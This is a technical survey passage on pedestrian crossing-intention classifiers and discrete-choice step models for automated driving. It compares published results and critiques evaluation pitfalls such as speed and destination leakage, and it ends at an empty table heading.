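Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recent classifier, ADAPT, in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*. ADAPT predicts the act of crossing, although the title says "intention". It takes four images and 41 numbers for each of 16 frames. The images are a crop around the pedestrian, a depth map of that crop, a depth map of the whole scene, and a map that labels every scene pixel with a category such as road or vehicle. The numbers are the car's speed, the four coordinates of the pedestrian's bounding box, and 36 values for the positions of the pedestrian's joints. The sequence of boxes is the pedestrian's past track, in pixels.

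An image network turns each picture into an 8 × 8 grid with 256 features per cell. Separately, two layers of Mamba turn the 41 numbers into 256 motion features per frame. Mamba is a type of network that processes a sequence and learns what to keep from earlier steps. The motion features can capture the box drifting toward the road while the car slows down.

ADAPT then combines the crop with its depth map, and the scene map with the scene's depth. Within each pair, the features of one image determine weights between 0 and 1 that scale the features of the other. The model averages the results over the grid to get a close-up summary and a scene summary for each frame. A small gate computes two weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the summaries, so the model can rely more on posture in one case and on the surroundings in another. The model also keeps the unweighted sum of the two summaries.

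Each frame now has three streams: the gated mixture, the sum and the motion features. An attention step scores how relevant stream j is to stream i,

S_ij = Q_i · K_j / √128,

where Q_i and K_j are learned projections of the two streams. For each stream, ADAPT keeps the two highest of its three scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding streams' contents. The idea is to shut out combinations that contribute mostly noise. When Rahman and colleagues kept all three scores, accuracy on PIE fell from 92% to 89%.

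Finally, a transformer, a network that uses attention to compare all the items in a sequence, combines the 16 frames into one vector. The last layers convert that vector into a probability of crossing, and ADAPT predicts that the pedestrian will cross if the probability is at least 0.5.

Because crossings are scarce, training multiplies the loss for each example by M/(2n), where M is the number of examples and n is the number in that example's class. If a quarter of the examples are crossings, each one gets a weight of 2 and every other example gets 0.67. This makes the model less likely to miss crossings, but it also raises the crossing probabilities it predicts. A later section shows how to correct them.

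ADAPT takes 17 ms per pedestrian, though preparing such inputs can take much longer than running the network. Landry and Akhloufi (2026) measured another model, TrajFusionNet+, at 33 ms for the network alone and 197 ms including preprocessing. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 m in 197 ms.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

Recall is the share of actual crossings that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged pedestrians who do cross. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-crossers that the model flags. Papers seldom report it, but it follows from the other two measures and the share of crossers π:

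false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × π/(1 − π).

The table gives results for three 2026 models. TrajFusionNet+ predicts the pedestrian's future boxes, draws them onto the camera image, and combines the result with a graph of the surrounding road, pavement, vehicles and people. ESIA (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) labels everyone in a scene jointly and penalises combinations that conflict with its estimates of who will act alike. The false-alarm rates are approximate and assume that 28% of the PIE examples and 18% of the JAAD examples are crossings.

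| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | PIE | 92% | 84% | 81% | 6% |
| ESIA | PIE | 92% | 86% | 88% | 6% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 93% | 86% | 88% | 6% |
| ESIA | JAAD, all pedestrians | 88% | 62% | 85% | 11% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | JAAD, all pedestrians | 89% | 65% | 82% | 10% |
| TrajFusionNet+, trained on both datasets, no speed input | PIE | 88% | 81% | 74% | 7% |
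| TrajFusionNet+, trained on both datasets, no speed input | JAAD, all pedestrians | 89% | 70% | 62% | 6% |

ADAPT and ESIA are equally accurate on PIE, but ADAPT misses 19% of the crossings and ESIA misses 12%. The table omits ADAPT's results on JAAD because the paper gives conflicting figures.

The false-alarm rates on JAAD look tolerable partly because the full dataset contains many bystanders, who are easy to classify. On JAAD-beh, ESIA's precision of 73%, recall of 87% and accuracy of 73% imply that it wrongly predicted that nearly half of the people who didn't cross would do so. These are the people near the road whom a car most needs to classify correctly. ESIA also misclassified some pedestrians who were heavily occluded, in dim light, or so distant that they took up few pixels.

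If a car acts on every false alarm, it brakes unnecessarily. The system described in *VLM-VPI* (2026) starts a braking sequence each time it wrongly classifies a pedestrian as not yielding. This happened in 3 of the 108 scenarios in which the pedestrian yielded (2.8%).

People make these mistakes too. In *NightSteps* (2026), volunteers watched night-time footage of 115 potential crossings in six cities. On average they recognised 86% of the crossings, and 76% of the pedestrians they flagged did cross. This suggests that half-second predictions from a dashcam won't get close to perfect recall, though it doesn't show that the models match people, because the footage is different.

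A model's inputs can also make its results look better than a car could achieve. In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report 84% recall on PSI's crossing class, with false alarms for 6% of non-crossers. On the larger second version of PSI, recall was 81% and the false-alarm rate was 39%. Some of the inputs come from explanations that PSI's annotators wrote to justify their labels. A car has no such text, and the text may reveal the label that the model has to predict.

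### How much the car's own speed gives away

Rasouli and Kotseruba also broke down their PIE test samples by the car's speed. When the car was stationary, 792 of 1,002 samples were crossings. Above 30 km/h, only 25 of 692 were. These counts allow a simple check. A rule that answers "cross" whenever the car is standing still, and "not cross" otherwise, would be 85% accurate, with 79% precision and 63% recall. One of the four neural networks they tested, SFGRU, was 83% accurate, and its published precision and F1 score imply a recall of about 55%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

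The rule works because people cross in front of cars that are waiting for them or for a light. In two thirds of the crossing samples, the car had a red light. These crossings are easy to predict and pose little danger, so a model can get a high average score while predicting the more dangerous crossings poorly.

The best of the four networks, PedFormer, had an average precision of 0.95 with the car stationary and 0.16 above 30 km/h. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.79 and 0.04 in these conditions. Much of the drop therefore occurs because pedestrians rarely cross in front of fast cars. The 25 samples are also too few for a firm estimate. The developer of a model meant to warn a moving car should still check its recall at that car's speed.

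Using the car's speed as an input has a further problem. A human was driving when these videos were recorded, and may have slowed down after seeing that the pedestrian was about to cross. A classifier can learn to predict crossing from the driver's reaction, but this clue is missing in an automated car that waits for the classifier before slowing down.

### What happens without retraining for each dataset

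Researchers usually train and test one copy of a model on PIE and another on JAAD. Landry and Akhloufi argue that this inflates the scores, since a carmaker won't retrain the model for every environment. They trained six models on the combined datasets and tested each model on PIE and JAAD separately. Because JAAD has no numerical speeds, they removed speed from the inputs.

The share of crossings that TrajFusionNet+ missed rose from 12% to 26% on PIE and from 18% to 38% on JAAD (last two rows of the table). Its accuracy on JAAD didn't change, because fewer false alarms made up for the extra missed crossings.

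Landry and Akhloufi also tested separately trained copies without the speed input, which shows how much of this comes from the joint training. These copies had 76% recall on PIE, so removing speed accounts for 12 of the 14 points lost there. On JAAD, their recall was 84%, and joint training lowered it to 62%. Part of that drop comes from answering "cross" more cautiously, since precision rose from 61% to 70%. But AUC, the chance that a random crosser gets a higher score than a random non-crosser, also fell, from 0.86 to 0.78. The criticism therefore holds up well on JAAD but only weakly on PIE.

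An older recurrent model did far worse. After joint training, it detected every crossing on JAAD, up from 81% when trained on JAAD alone, but its precision and accuracy were both 20%, which means it predicted "cross" for practically everyone. Joint training is still a mild test because the model trains on examples from both datasets, whereas a car may be driving in a new city with no training examples from there.

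### Three and four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You counted 40 papers on crossing prediction and found only 14 that tested predictions more than two seconds ahead. They argue that a longer horizon requires different evidence. Four seconds before the event, 38% of the crossers in the PIE dataset were moving toward the road, but so were 30% of the non-crossers. Head direction was more informative, with 73% of the crossers and 37% of the non-crossers having their heads turned to the road. A turned head raises the probability of crossing from 27%, the share of all the pedestrians who crossed, to about 42%.

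GLANCE-LT uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. The model receives eight of the 16 frames with the pedestrian outlined in red, a sentence giving the car's speed, and a list of cues to check, such as gaze, waiting, the traffic light and other people crossing. The system takes the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word and rescales them to sum to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the resulting score and the score from TrEP, a smaller network whose only inputs are the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed.

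On PIE, the combination reached an F1 of 0.73 at 3 s and 0.66 at 4 s, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for TrEP alone. Vinkestijn and You don't report recall, but the F1 scores, the accuracies and the 27% share of crossers imply that the combination, the best system, detected about 80% of crossings 3 s ahead and 68% 4 s ahead. At both horizons, it also wrongly predicted that roughly 14–15% of non-crossers would cross. The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because the researchers tuned the decision threshold on half of the test set before scoring the other half.

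Without TrEP, the vision-language model did no better at 4 s with all seven cues than with the car's speed alone. Its F1 was 0.55 with all seven, 0.56 with only the speed, and 0.38 with the other six.

Vinkestijn and You also tested the PIE-trained models on JAAD-beh, which is closer to moving a car to a new city. At 4 s, TrEP's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the vision-language model's was 0.63. They take this as a sign that the vision-language model generalises better. That may be true, but JAAD has only 59 usable windows at that horizon, about 20 of them crossings, so the standard error of each AUC is around 0.08. None of the models they tested beat the F1 of 0.51 that labelling every window "cross" would have given. The longer-horizon results are encouraging within one city, but they are very weak evidence of how the models would perform in another.

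### What a planner must add to the label

A crossing label leaves out most of what happens after the decision to go. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) divides crossings into three kinds of decision: whether and when to step out, how to respond if the situation becomes unsafe partway, and whether to cross all the lanes at once or wait between them. The binary label covers only the "whether" in the first. Researchers can make the labels more detailed, as *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) does with seven categories that include waiting and going toward the crossing point, and the next section takes up finer action sets. But a planner with only a crossing probability has to fill in the rest:

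P(in the car's strip on arrival) = P(cross) × P(in the strip on arrival | cross).

In the kerb example, the first factor is 0.3 and the second is 1, because anyone who crosses steps out at once, so the risk is 30%. In the usual benchmark, however, the classifier's 0.3 would be the probability of stepping out between one and two seconds from now. A walker needs 1.8 s to reach the strip and the car arrives in 2.9 s, so only those who step out within about 1.1 s will be in its way. If every moment between one and two seconds is equally likely, that is roughly a tenth of the crossings, so the same output of 0.3 corresponds to a risk of about 3%.

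Speed matters just as much. A person who sets off after 1.5 s and walks has not reached the car's path when the car arrives, but one who runs at 3 m/s is 4.1 m out and inside it. Someone who stops partway is clear of the car at 2 m out but in front of it at 3 m. The planner also needs the place where the person will step out, because someone who first walks 10 m along the pavement will cross a different part of the car's path.

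The planner also has to deal with predictions that change from one moment to the next. When Rasouli and Kotseruba scored PedFormer on whole encounters in the PIE dataset, averaging its probabilities over each encounter gave an F1 of 0.82. Counting an encounter as wrong if the prediction changed during it lowered the F1 to 0.65. A car that followed every change would repeatedly brake and release, so the planner needs a rule for combining successive predictions.

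Finally, the probability of crossing depends on what the car does. The training labels record whether pedestrians crossed given how a human driver slowed down or didn't. Some of the people labelled "not crossing" would have crossed in front of an automated car that yielded more readily. The planner therefore needs a crossing probability for each speed profile it evaluates, and none of the classifiers above provides this.

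## Choosing the next step from a small set of moves

A pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb can still slow down, hurry or change direction, and any of these may determine whether the car's path is clear. A model with a finer action set can describe these moves by giving a probability for each one the pedestrian might make in the next second, rather than a single probability of crossing. Transport researchers build these models with methods they first developed to study how people choose between travel options, such as car and bus.

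### Utility and the logit formula

A discrete choice model gives every option i a utility,

U_i = V_i + ε_i.

The modeller computes V_i from measurable things, usually as a weighted sum. For a walking move, these might be the angle between the move and the direction of the person's destination, and the distance to the nearest car. ε_i stands for everything else that makes the option more or less attractive, such as a friend calling from the far pavement. The person picks the option with the highest U, but the modeller can't observe ε and so can only predict each option's probability.

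Duives (2025), in *Pedestrian travel choice behavior and modeling*, points out that this theory assumes people are rational, know every option and can trade one attribute against another. Pedestrians crossing a road don't compare the utilities of nine moves, but a forecaster can still use the theory if it produces good probabilities.

If the ε terms are independent and all follow the same extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probabilities are

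P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

This formula is the multinomial logit. Machine-learning engineers call it softmax and use it as the last step of most neural classifiers. Only differences in utility matter, since adding 1 to every V doesn't change the probabilities. The modeller fits the weights by maximising the log-likelihood of the choices people made.

Suppose the pedestrian from the kerb is now 1.4 m into the road, walking at 1.4 m/s, and can halve that speed, keep it or increase it by half. Let the utilities be 0 for slowing down, 1 for keeping pace and −0.5 for speeding up. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum, 4.33, gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. A second later, these moves would put the pedestrian 2.1, 2.8 or 3.5 m from the kerb. The car's strip begins at 2.5 m, so the pedestrian would be in it after keeping pace or speeding up, which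 have a combined probability of 0.77. If the car were closer, and this added 1 to the utility of slowing down, the probabilities would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the probability of being in the strip would fall to 0.55.

A planner can use this output more easily than a crossing label. Each move has a speed and a direction, and the person is already walking, so the planner doesn't have to guess a starting time.

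### What happens when two moves are nearly the same

When slowing down became more attractive in the example, keeping pace and speeding up each lost 28% of their probability. This always happens in a multinomial logit, because the ratio of two probabilities,

P(i)/P(j) = exp(V_i − V_j),

doesn't involve any third option. The property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Train (2010), in *Logit*, a textbook chapter, the logit formula was originally a consequence of this property, which Luce took as an assumption in 1959.

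The property distorts the predicted probabilities when options resemble each other. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to slow down or keep going. The modeller splits "keep going" into "straight on" and "veering slightly left", and gives each the utility that "keep going" had. The logit then assigns each of the three moves a probability of one third. The probability that the pedestrian keeps going has risen from 0.50 to 0.67, although only the list of moves has changed.

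Refitting the model to the new list can restore the average shares, but the model will still mispredict how people respond to a change. If a puddle makes veering left unattractive, most people who would have veered left will probably go straight on. The logit instead reallocates them to all the remaining moves, including slowing down, in proportion to how likely those moves already were. This error comes from assuming that the ε terms are independent. Someone who is late for work, for example, has an unobserved reason to keep up their speed, which raises the ε terms for both going straight on and veering left without slowing down.

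A nested logit allows for such shared causes by grouping similar options into nests. Each nest has a coefficient λ between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing an option is the probability of its nest times its probability within the nest:

P(nest) is proportional to (Σ_j exp(V_j/λ))^λ, summed over the options in the nest;

P(i | nest) = exp(V_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(V_j/λ).

With λ = 1, this is the plain logit. As λ approaches 0, the options in a nest behave more and more like a single option. If "straight on" and "veering left" form a nest and all utilities are zero, the probability of slowing down is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This probability is 0.33 at λ = 1 and 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and it approaches the original 0.50 as λ approaches 0.

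Walking moves fall into overlapping groups. Speeding up while veering left shares its change in speed with speeding up straight ahead, and its direction with slowing down while veering left. A cross-nested logit therefore lets each move belong partly to several nests and adds up its probability over them.

### Thirty-three cells around a walker

Antonini, Bierlaire and Weber (2006), in *Discrete choice models of pedestrian walking behavior*, applied these models to a person's next step. An earlier paper of theirs, *Simulation of Pedestrian Behaviour using a Discrete Choice Model* (2004), describes the grid of possible steps. A walker can halve their speed, keep it or increase it by half, in any of eleven directions, which gives 33 cells. The directions are closer together near the walker's current heading. The grid moves with the walker and grows with their speed.

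In the 2004 model, the utility of a cell depends on how far it is from the walker's current heading and from the direction of the destination, how many people are in the way, and how fast the walker is moving. Antonini and colleagues fitted the model to 1,410 choices from 36 trajectories. The cross-nested version had a mean log-likelihood of −2.42 per choice, compared with −3.50 if every cell were equally likely. A more flexible version, with random terms for the directions, reached −2.40.

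*Specification, estimation and validation of a pedestrian walking behavior model* (Robin, Antonini and colleagues, 2007 report, 2009 journal article) keeps the 33 cells and describes interactions between people in more detail. One new term makes speeding up or slowing down more attractive if someone ahead is walking the same way at a different speed. Another makes cells less attractive if they bring the walker close to someone coming the other way. The researchers fitted 24 parameters to 9,281 choices by 190 people at a large pedestrian crossing in Sendai, Japan. They used five overlapping nests, three for the speed changes and two for central and other directions.

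The fitted model's mean log-likelihood was −1.51, compared with −1.94 for a model that always gave each cell its overall share as its probability. Robin and colleagues then applied the fitted model, unchanged, to 47,481 positions from a walking experiment in Delft, in the Netherlands. It scored −1.09, while the overall shares scored −1.51 even when they were calculated from the Delft data. Few of the forecasting models in earlier sections have been tested this way on data from another continent.

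In the same test, the model predicted a change of speed in 14% of the Delft steps, but people changed speed in only 3.4% of them. Robin and colleagues suspect that the experimental instructions made people walk more evenly than they would in a street. That is plausible, but it also means that such a model's probabilities for slowing down and speeding up may not carry over to a new place. Neither the 2004 model nor the Sendai model has a term for a car.

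### Two moves, then nine, in front of a car

Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, added the car but started with only two moves, slowing down and speeding up. They took 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording car in nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and divided their tracks into 1,875 one-second steps. The model chose the right move in 58% of the validation steps, compared with 52% for always choosing "slowing down".

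The labels probably explain much of this weak result. A step counted as slowing down if the new speed was less than 0.99 times the old one, and otherwise as speeding up. This divides the data almost exactly in half, but someone who keeps a constant speed counts as speeding up. For a person walking at 1.4 m/s, a 1% drop in speed shortens the distance covered in a second by 1.4 cm, which is probably less than the tracking error. Al-Haideri and Farooq note that many steps lie near the boundary and that a richer set of moves might help.

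Their March 2026 study uses the nine moves described earlier and adds tracks from Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. After exclusions, 2,693 steps remained, 1,830 from nuScenes and 863 from Argoverse 2. The researchers used 1,850 of them for training. Keeping pace straight ahead was the most common move, at 20% of all steps. The three most common moves, all straight ahead, accounted for 44%.

In this action set, a constant-velocity forecast always chooses the middle cell, so it would be right in only 20% of steps. That figure depends on where the cell boundaries are drawn, so it doesn't show that these pedestrians walked erratically. In Sendai, people kept their speed in 82% of steps, compared with 38% here, but Robin and colleagues counted anything from 0.75 to 1.25 times the current speed as constant, while Al-Haideri and Farooq set their boundaries from the distribution of their own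 data. Noise in tracks recorded from a moving car may also contribute to the difference. Accuracy and log-likelihood can't be compared between studies with different action sets, because a wider middle cell would improve both without any better understanding of pedestrians.

The plain logit in the March study has six weights. Three are constants for slowing down, speeding up and turning. A fourth multiplies the inverse of the distance to the car and affects every move that changes speed. The remaining two multiply measures of collision risk, one for a car ahead of the pedestrian and one for a car behind. Each measure is

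(how directly the car lies ahead or behind) / (1 + time to collision in seconds).

A car straight ahead and two seconds from collision scores 1/3. A car at 45° with the same time to collision scores about 0.24. Risk from the front affects only the three moves that slow the pedestrian down, and risk from behind affects only the three that speed the pedestrian up.

Al-Haideri and Farooq also fitted four nested models in which pairs of cells share unobserved causes. Two set how much a pair shares by whether the cells touch, a third sets it by the distance between them, and the fourth estimates it from the data.

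### A neural correction to the utilities

The remaining model in the comparison is ResLogit, which Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, designed for choices of transport. It starts with the ordinary utilities V and passes them through M layers, each of which subtracts a correction:

h⁽⁰⁾ = V

h⁽ᵐ⁾ = h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ − ln(1 + exp(h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᵐ⁾)), for m = 1, …, M

P(i) = exp(h_i⁽ᴹ⁾) / Σ_j exp(h_j⁽ᴹ⁾).

Here h is a row of nine numbers, one for each move, and the logarithm and exponential apply to each number separately. W⁽ᵐ⁾ is a nine-by-nine table of weights learned from the data. Each weight determines how the utility of one move affects the correction to another. The modeller no longer has to decide in advance which moves are similar. If all the weights are zero, each layer subtracts ln 2 from every utility and the result is the plain logit.

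Wong and Farooq illustrate the correction with a traveller who can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus, each with a utility of 1. The two buses are practically the same option, so the car should get a probability of about 0.5, but the plain logit gives it 0.33. Wong and Farooq set the weights by hand, with +1 between the two buses and −1 between the car and each bus. One layer subtracts 0.127 from the car's utility and 0.693 from each bus's, which raises the car's probability to 0.47.

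This flexibility has a theoretical drawback. The corrected utility of one option depends on the attributes of all the others, and Wong and Farooq acknowledge that the model is no longer consistent with utility maximisation. Making one move more attractive could even raise the probability of a different move. This may not matter for planning, but it matters to an engineer who wants to say that a pedestrian slowed down because that move had the highest utility.

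In the March study, ResLogit had two layers. The table compares it with the other models and with two baselines that use no information about the situation. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the moves pedestrians actually made.

| Forecast | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability | Uses the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all nine moves | −2.197 | 11.1% | No |
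| Overall share of each move | −2.154 | 11.6% | No |
| Plain logit, training steps | −2.147 | 11.7% | No |
| Best nested model, training steps | −2.137 | 11.8% | No |
| ResLogit, training steps | −1.716 | 18.0% | Yes |
| ResLogit, test steps | −1.841 | 15.9% | Yes |

The plain logit predicts hardly better than the overall shares, even on the steps used to fit it. The distance to the car and the two collision risks therefore did almost nothing to help predict what a particular pedestrian would do next. The best nested model, which fixes the overlap by distance, improves on the plain logit by 0.01 per step. That is more than chance would explain if the steps were independent, but it raises the typical probability by only a tenth of a percentage point.

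Al-Haideri and Farooq suggest that the nested models did poorly because the grid is small and symmetrical, which makes it hard to estimate how moves are related. A simpler possible reason is that the measured variables barely shift the utilities from one step to the next. Nests mainly change where probability goes when the utilities change, so they would have little to redirect. It would be premature to conclude from this evidence that neighbouring moves have no shared causes, or that nested models can't represent them.

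### The destination a car cannot know

ResLogit's improvement of 0.43 per step over the plain logit is large, and about 0.3 of it remains on the test steps. But the comparison changed two things at once, because ResLogit had both the residual layers and two variables that the other models didn't get: the distance from each cell to the pedestrian's destination, and the angle between the cell and the destination. The destination was the pedestrian's last observed position.

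A car can't have this information, because the last position lies in the future. At the last usable step of each track, the "destination" is exactly where the pedestrian will be one second later, so the cell nearest to it is nearly always the right answer. The February study averaged about 14 usable steps per pedestrian, so if the tracks in the March study are similar, this affects about one step in fourteen. At earlier steps, the destination reveals less about the next move, but still something. For example, if someone hesitates in the road and returns to the kerb, the model is given a last position near the kerb before the person turns round.

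The fitted weights also support this, since only the two destination weights could be reliably distinguished from zero in the real data. Testing a plain logit with the destination variables, or a ResLogit without them, would separate the effect of those variables from that of the residual layers. Al-Haideri and Farooq published neither test, so the gain can't be credited to the residual layers alone.

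The layers may well have contributed. In Wong and Farooq's own test, on 60,365 trips that people in Montreal recorded with their phones, a plain logit correctly predicted the means of transport for 72.0% of the held-out trips and a 16-layer ResLogit for 76.7%. That comparison didn't depend on an extra pair of variables. But its training set had 42,256 trips, more than twenty times as many examples as the pedestrian study, and choosing a means of transport is a very different decision from choosing the next step when walking.

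The walking models of Antonini and Robin have a similar weakness. Antonini and colleagues assumed that the destination was known, and Robin and colleagues used the last position at which each person was visible as the destination. This matters less in a simulator, where the modeller decides where everyone is going, and at a crossing, where most people are heading for the other side. The Sendai and Delft scores are still better than a buyer should expect from a car, which would have to estimate the destination, for example with the goal probabilities described earlier, and average the move probabilities over the possible goals. A buyer should ask for the score of this combined forecast, made using only the positions observed so far.

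The study also gives two values for ResLogit's Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better. AIC is 2k − 2 × (total log-likelihood), where k is the number of parameters. Counting only the eight weights of the linear utility gives 6,366, the value in the study's results table. Adding the 162 weights in the two residual layers (81 each) gives 6,690, the value in the text. The higher figure is fairer, and Wong and Farooq also counted the residual weights in their original paper. ResLogit ranks ahead of the best nested model on either figure, since that model's AIC is 7,924, but neither figure corrects for the difference in inputs.

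### How useful is one right move in three?

On the test steps, ResLogit's most probable move was correct 32% of the time, and its top three included the correct move 67% of the time. Always predicting the most common move would be correct about 20% of the time, and the three most common moves would include the correct one about 44% of the time. Al-Haideri and Farooq stress that most errors fell on neighbouring cells, which they consider less harmful than confusing, say, slowing down with speeding up.

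That pattern is less impressive than it sounds, partly because most pairs of cells in a three-by-three grid are neighbours. If touching at a corner counts, the middle cell has eight neighbours, each edge cell five and each corner cell three, so a wrong answer picked at random would land next to the right one 56% of the time. Neighbouring cells can also differ in whether they put the pedestrian in the car's strip. In the example at the start of this section, slowing down leaves the pedestrian 2.1 m from the kerb, outside the strip, while keeping pace puts them at 2.8 m, inside it.

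Accuracy rose above 80% when the researchers replaced the real steps with synthetic ones. They drew the inputs from distributions 1.5 times as wide as the real ones and used the fitted model to generate the choices. They describe this as a check of the method's internal consistency. It shows that the fitting procedure can recover a rule when people follow it. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on real steps mainly to a lack of variety in the data. Real pedestrians may also be acting on things the model has no variable for, such as where they are looking.

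The model has one advantage over the crossing classifiers of the previous section. Its utilities include the car's distance and closing time, so a planner could in principle compute the probabilities separately for braking and for driving on. With the present weights, though, the two sets of probabilities might barely differ, or the difference might not be meaningful, because the data don't give a reliable estimate of the car's effect.

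### Moves that have no cell

Every action set leaves out some movements. Al-Haideri and Farooq dropped 270 of the 1,133 Argoverse 2 steps (24%) and 340 of the 2,170 nuScenes steps (16%). They dropped a step if its change of speed or heading fell outside the grid, or if it was the last in a track and had no next position. They don't report these two groups separately, so the number of unusual moves is unknown. If the nuScenes pedestrians are the same 137 as in the February study, their last steps account for 137 of the 340 exclusions, and the other 200 or so, about 9% of all steps, fell outside the grid. Robin and colleagues lost a similar share, 919 of 10,200 observations, which they attributed to poor image resolution and extreme changes of speed.

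Some of these steps are surely tracking errors, but others may be the abrupt moves that matter most for safety. In the February study, the limits were a new speed of 2.17 times the old one and a turn of 80°. A person walking at 1 m/s who starts running at 3 m/s is outside these limits, and so is someone who turns back. Because the moves are relative to the current speed, the pedestrian at the kerb can't appear in this kind of data until after the first step. Antonini and colleagues added a 34th option, standing still, to their grid for use in simulations, but they didn't fit it to data.

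A car on the road can't exclude a pedestrian's step because it doesn't fit one of the nine moves. The probabilities of those moves add up to 1, so any other move has a probability of zero, and a single such step would make the log-likelihood minus infinity. The published scores avoid this only because the same filter removed these steps from the test data. A developer could add a tenth option for "anything else", fit it to the excluded steps after removing obvious tracking errors, and give the planner a cautious range of positions for it. The developer would still need a separate model of pedestrians waiting at the kerb and setting off.

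### From one second to five

Covering the 2.9 s of the kerb example takes three one-second moves. With nine options each second, there are 9³ = 729 sequences of three moves and 9⁵ = 59,049 sequences of five. With the 33 cells of Antonini and colleagues, five steps would give more than 39 million sequences. If two pedestrians react to each other, the forecaster has to consider pairs of sequences, and nine options each second over five seconds give about 3.5 billion pairs.

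A forecaster can avoid computing every possible sequence of moves by merging the many that end in nearly the same place, or by drawing a sample. Antonini and colleagues' simulator uses sampling. Every 0.9 s, it computes the probabilities of each simulated pedestrian's possible moves, uses them to draw one move at random, and updates everyone's position. Like other samplers, it may miss rare but dangerous sequences.

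Errors also build up from step to step. If the right move is among the top three 67% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will be among the top three for three steps in a row only 30% of the time. A planner that kept only the top three moves at each step would usually lose the true sequence, although some of the sequences it kept might end near the true position.

Relative speed changes can also compound into unrealistic speeds. If speeding up multiplies speed by 1.5 and slowing down halves it, someone who starts at 1.4 m/s and speeds up five times reaches 10.6 m/s, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter. Someone who instead slows down five times drops to 4 cm/s and needs nine steps of speeding up to return to a normal walk. Robin and colleagues counter this with terms that make speeding up less attractive to people who are already fast and slowing down less attractive to people who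 are already slow. The nine-move model has no such term. It predicts a single step without using earlier ones, and Al-Haideri and Farooq leave longer forecasts to later work.

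## Combining a choice among actions with coordinate corrections

A forecasting model can use a short list of actions and still predict exact coordinates. It scores a finite set of template paths, such as waiting and walking straight across, and predicts a correction in metres for each. Researchers often call these templates anchor trajectories, or anchors. Because the model scores waiting and crossing separately, it doesn't average them into a path between the two. The corrections restore detail that a small action set loses, such as the difference between a brisk walk and a slow one.

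### One loss with two parts

Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, describe the usual way to train such a model. For an input x, their network outputs a probability π for each anchor. For every anchor and future time step t, it also outputs an offset μ and a covariance C. Each recorded path s then enters the loss in three steps:

1. Find the anchor k that lies nearest to the recorded path.
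2. Penalise a low probability for that anchor with the cross-entropy, −log π_k.
3. Penalise the distance that remains after the offset, using the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian.

Together these give

loss = −log π_k(x) − Σ_t log N(s_t; a_t + μ_t(x), C_t(x)),

where a_t is the position of anchor k at step t, and μ_t and C_t are the outputs for that anchor. Some models use squared error or smooth L1 for the last term and add a weight to balance the two parts.

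Like the best-of-K loss described earlier, this loss corrects only the closest guess. But the anchors don't move during training, so the guesses are less likely to collapse into one. The cross-entropy also pushes each probability toward the true share of paths nearest to that anchor, which avoids the flattening that best-of-K training causes. The output is a mixture of Gaussians whose weights apply to whole paths, as in Trajectron++.

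Suppose the model has two anchors for the pedestrian at the kerb. "Wait" stays at 0 m, and "walk" sets off at once at 1.4 m/s and is 4.0 m into the road when the car arrives. Someone who also sets off at once but walks at 1.25 m/s is 3.6 m into the road by then. "Walk" is the nearest anchor, with a rounding error of 0.4 m. If something visible, such as a walking stick, predicts the slower pace, the network can learn an offset of −0.4 m and remove the error.

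Suppose that 70% of pedestrians in this situation wait, 20% set off at once and 10% set off one second late, and that nothing in the input distinguishes them. The late starters are 2.6 m out when the car arrives, just inside its strip. But their path over the whole 2.9 s averages 0.9 m from "wait" and 1.2 m from "walk", so training counts them as waiting. The model learns probabilities of 0.8 for "wait" and 0.2 for "walk".

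One in eight of the paths assigned to "wait" now ends 2.6 m from the kerb. The network has only one offset per anchor, so it averages these late starters with the people who wait. The best-fitting Gaussian for that anchor is centred at 0.3 m, with a standard deviation of 0.9 m, and has less than 1% of its probability inside the strip. The planner therefore computes a risk of about 20% when the true risk is 30%. A third anchor for late starts would help, but more data of the same kind wouldn't.

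### Four versions of the idea

*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) uses a large set of feasible paths and does not correct them. Chai and colleagues use fewer paths and correct them. *Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, 2021) presents a model that chooses among moves for the next 0.4 s, defined relative to the pedestrian's current speed and direction. Each move's score is the sum of a neural network's output and the utility from a discrete choice model. The utility is higher for moves that keep direction or follow people ahead, and lower for moves that lead into occupied space or likely collisions. The model then refines each move with a Gaussian offset.

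*TSC-Net* (Hu and Cham, 2025) makes a grid forecast with a correction, scoring patches of ground. The network first picks the cell where the pedestrian will end up, adds an offset from the cell's centre, and then fills in the path with a smaller grid at each step. Its loss also differs from the one above, combining a squared-error type of loss on both the scores and the offsets with a term for the random variable that generates different goals.

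| Model | Finite set | Correction | Test data | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
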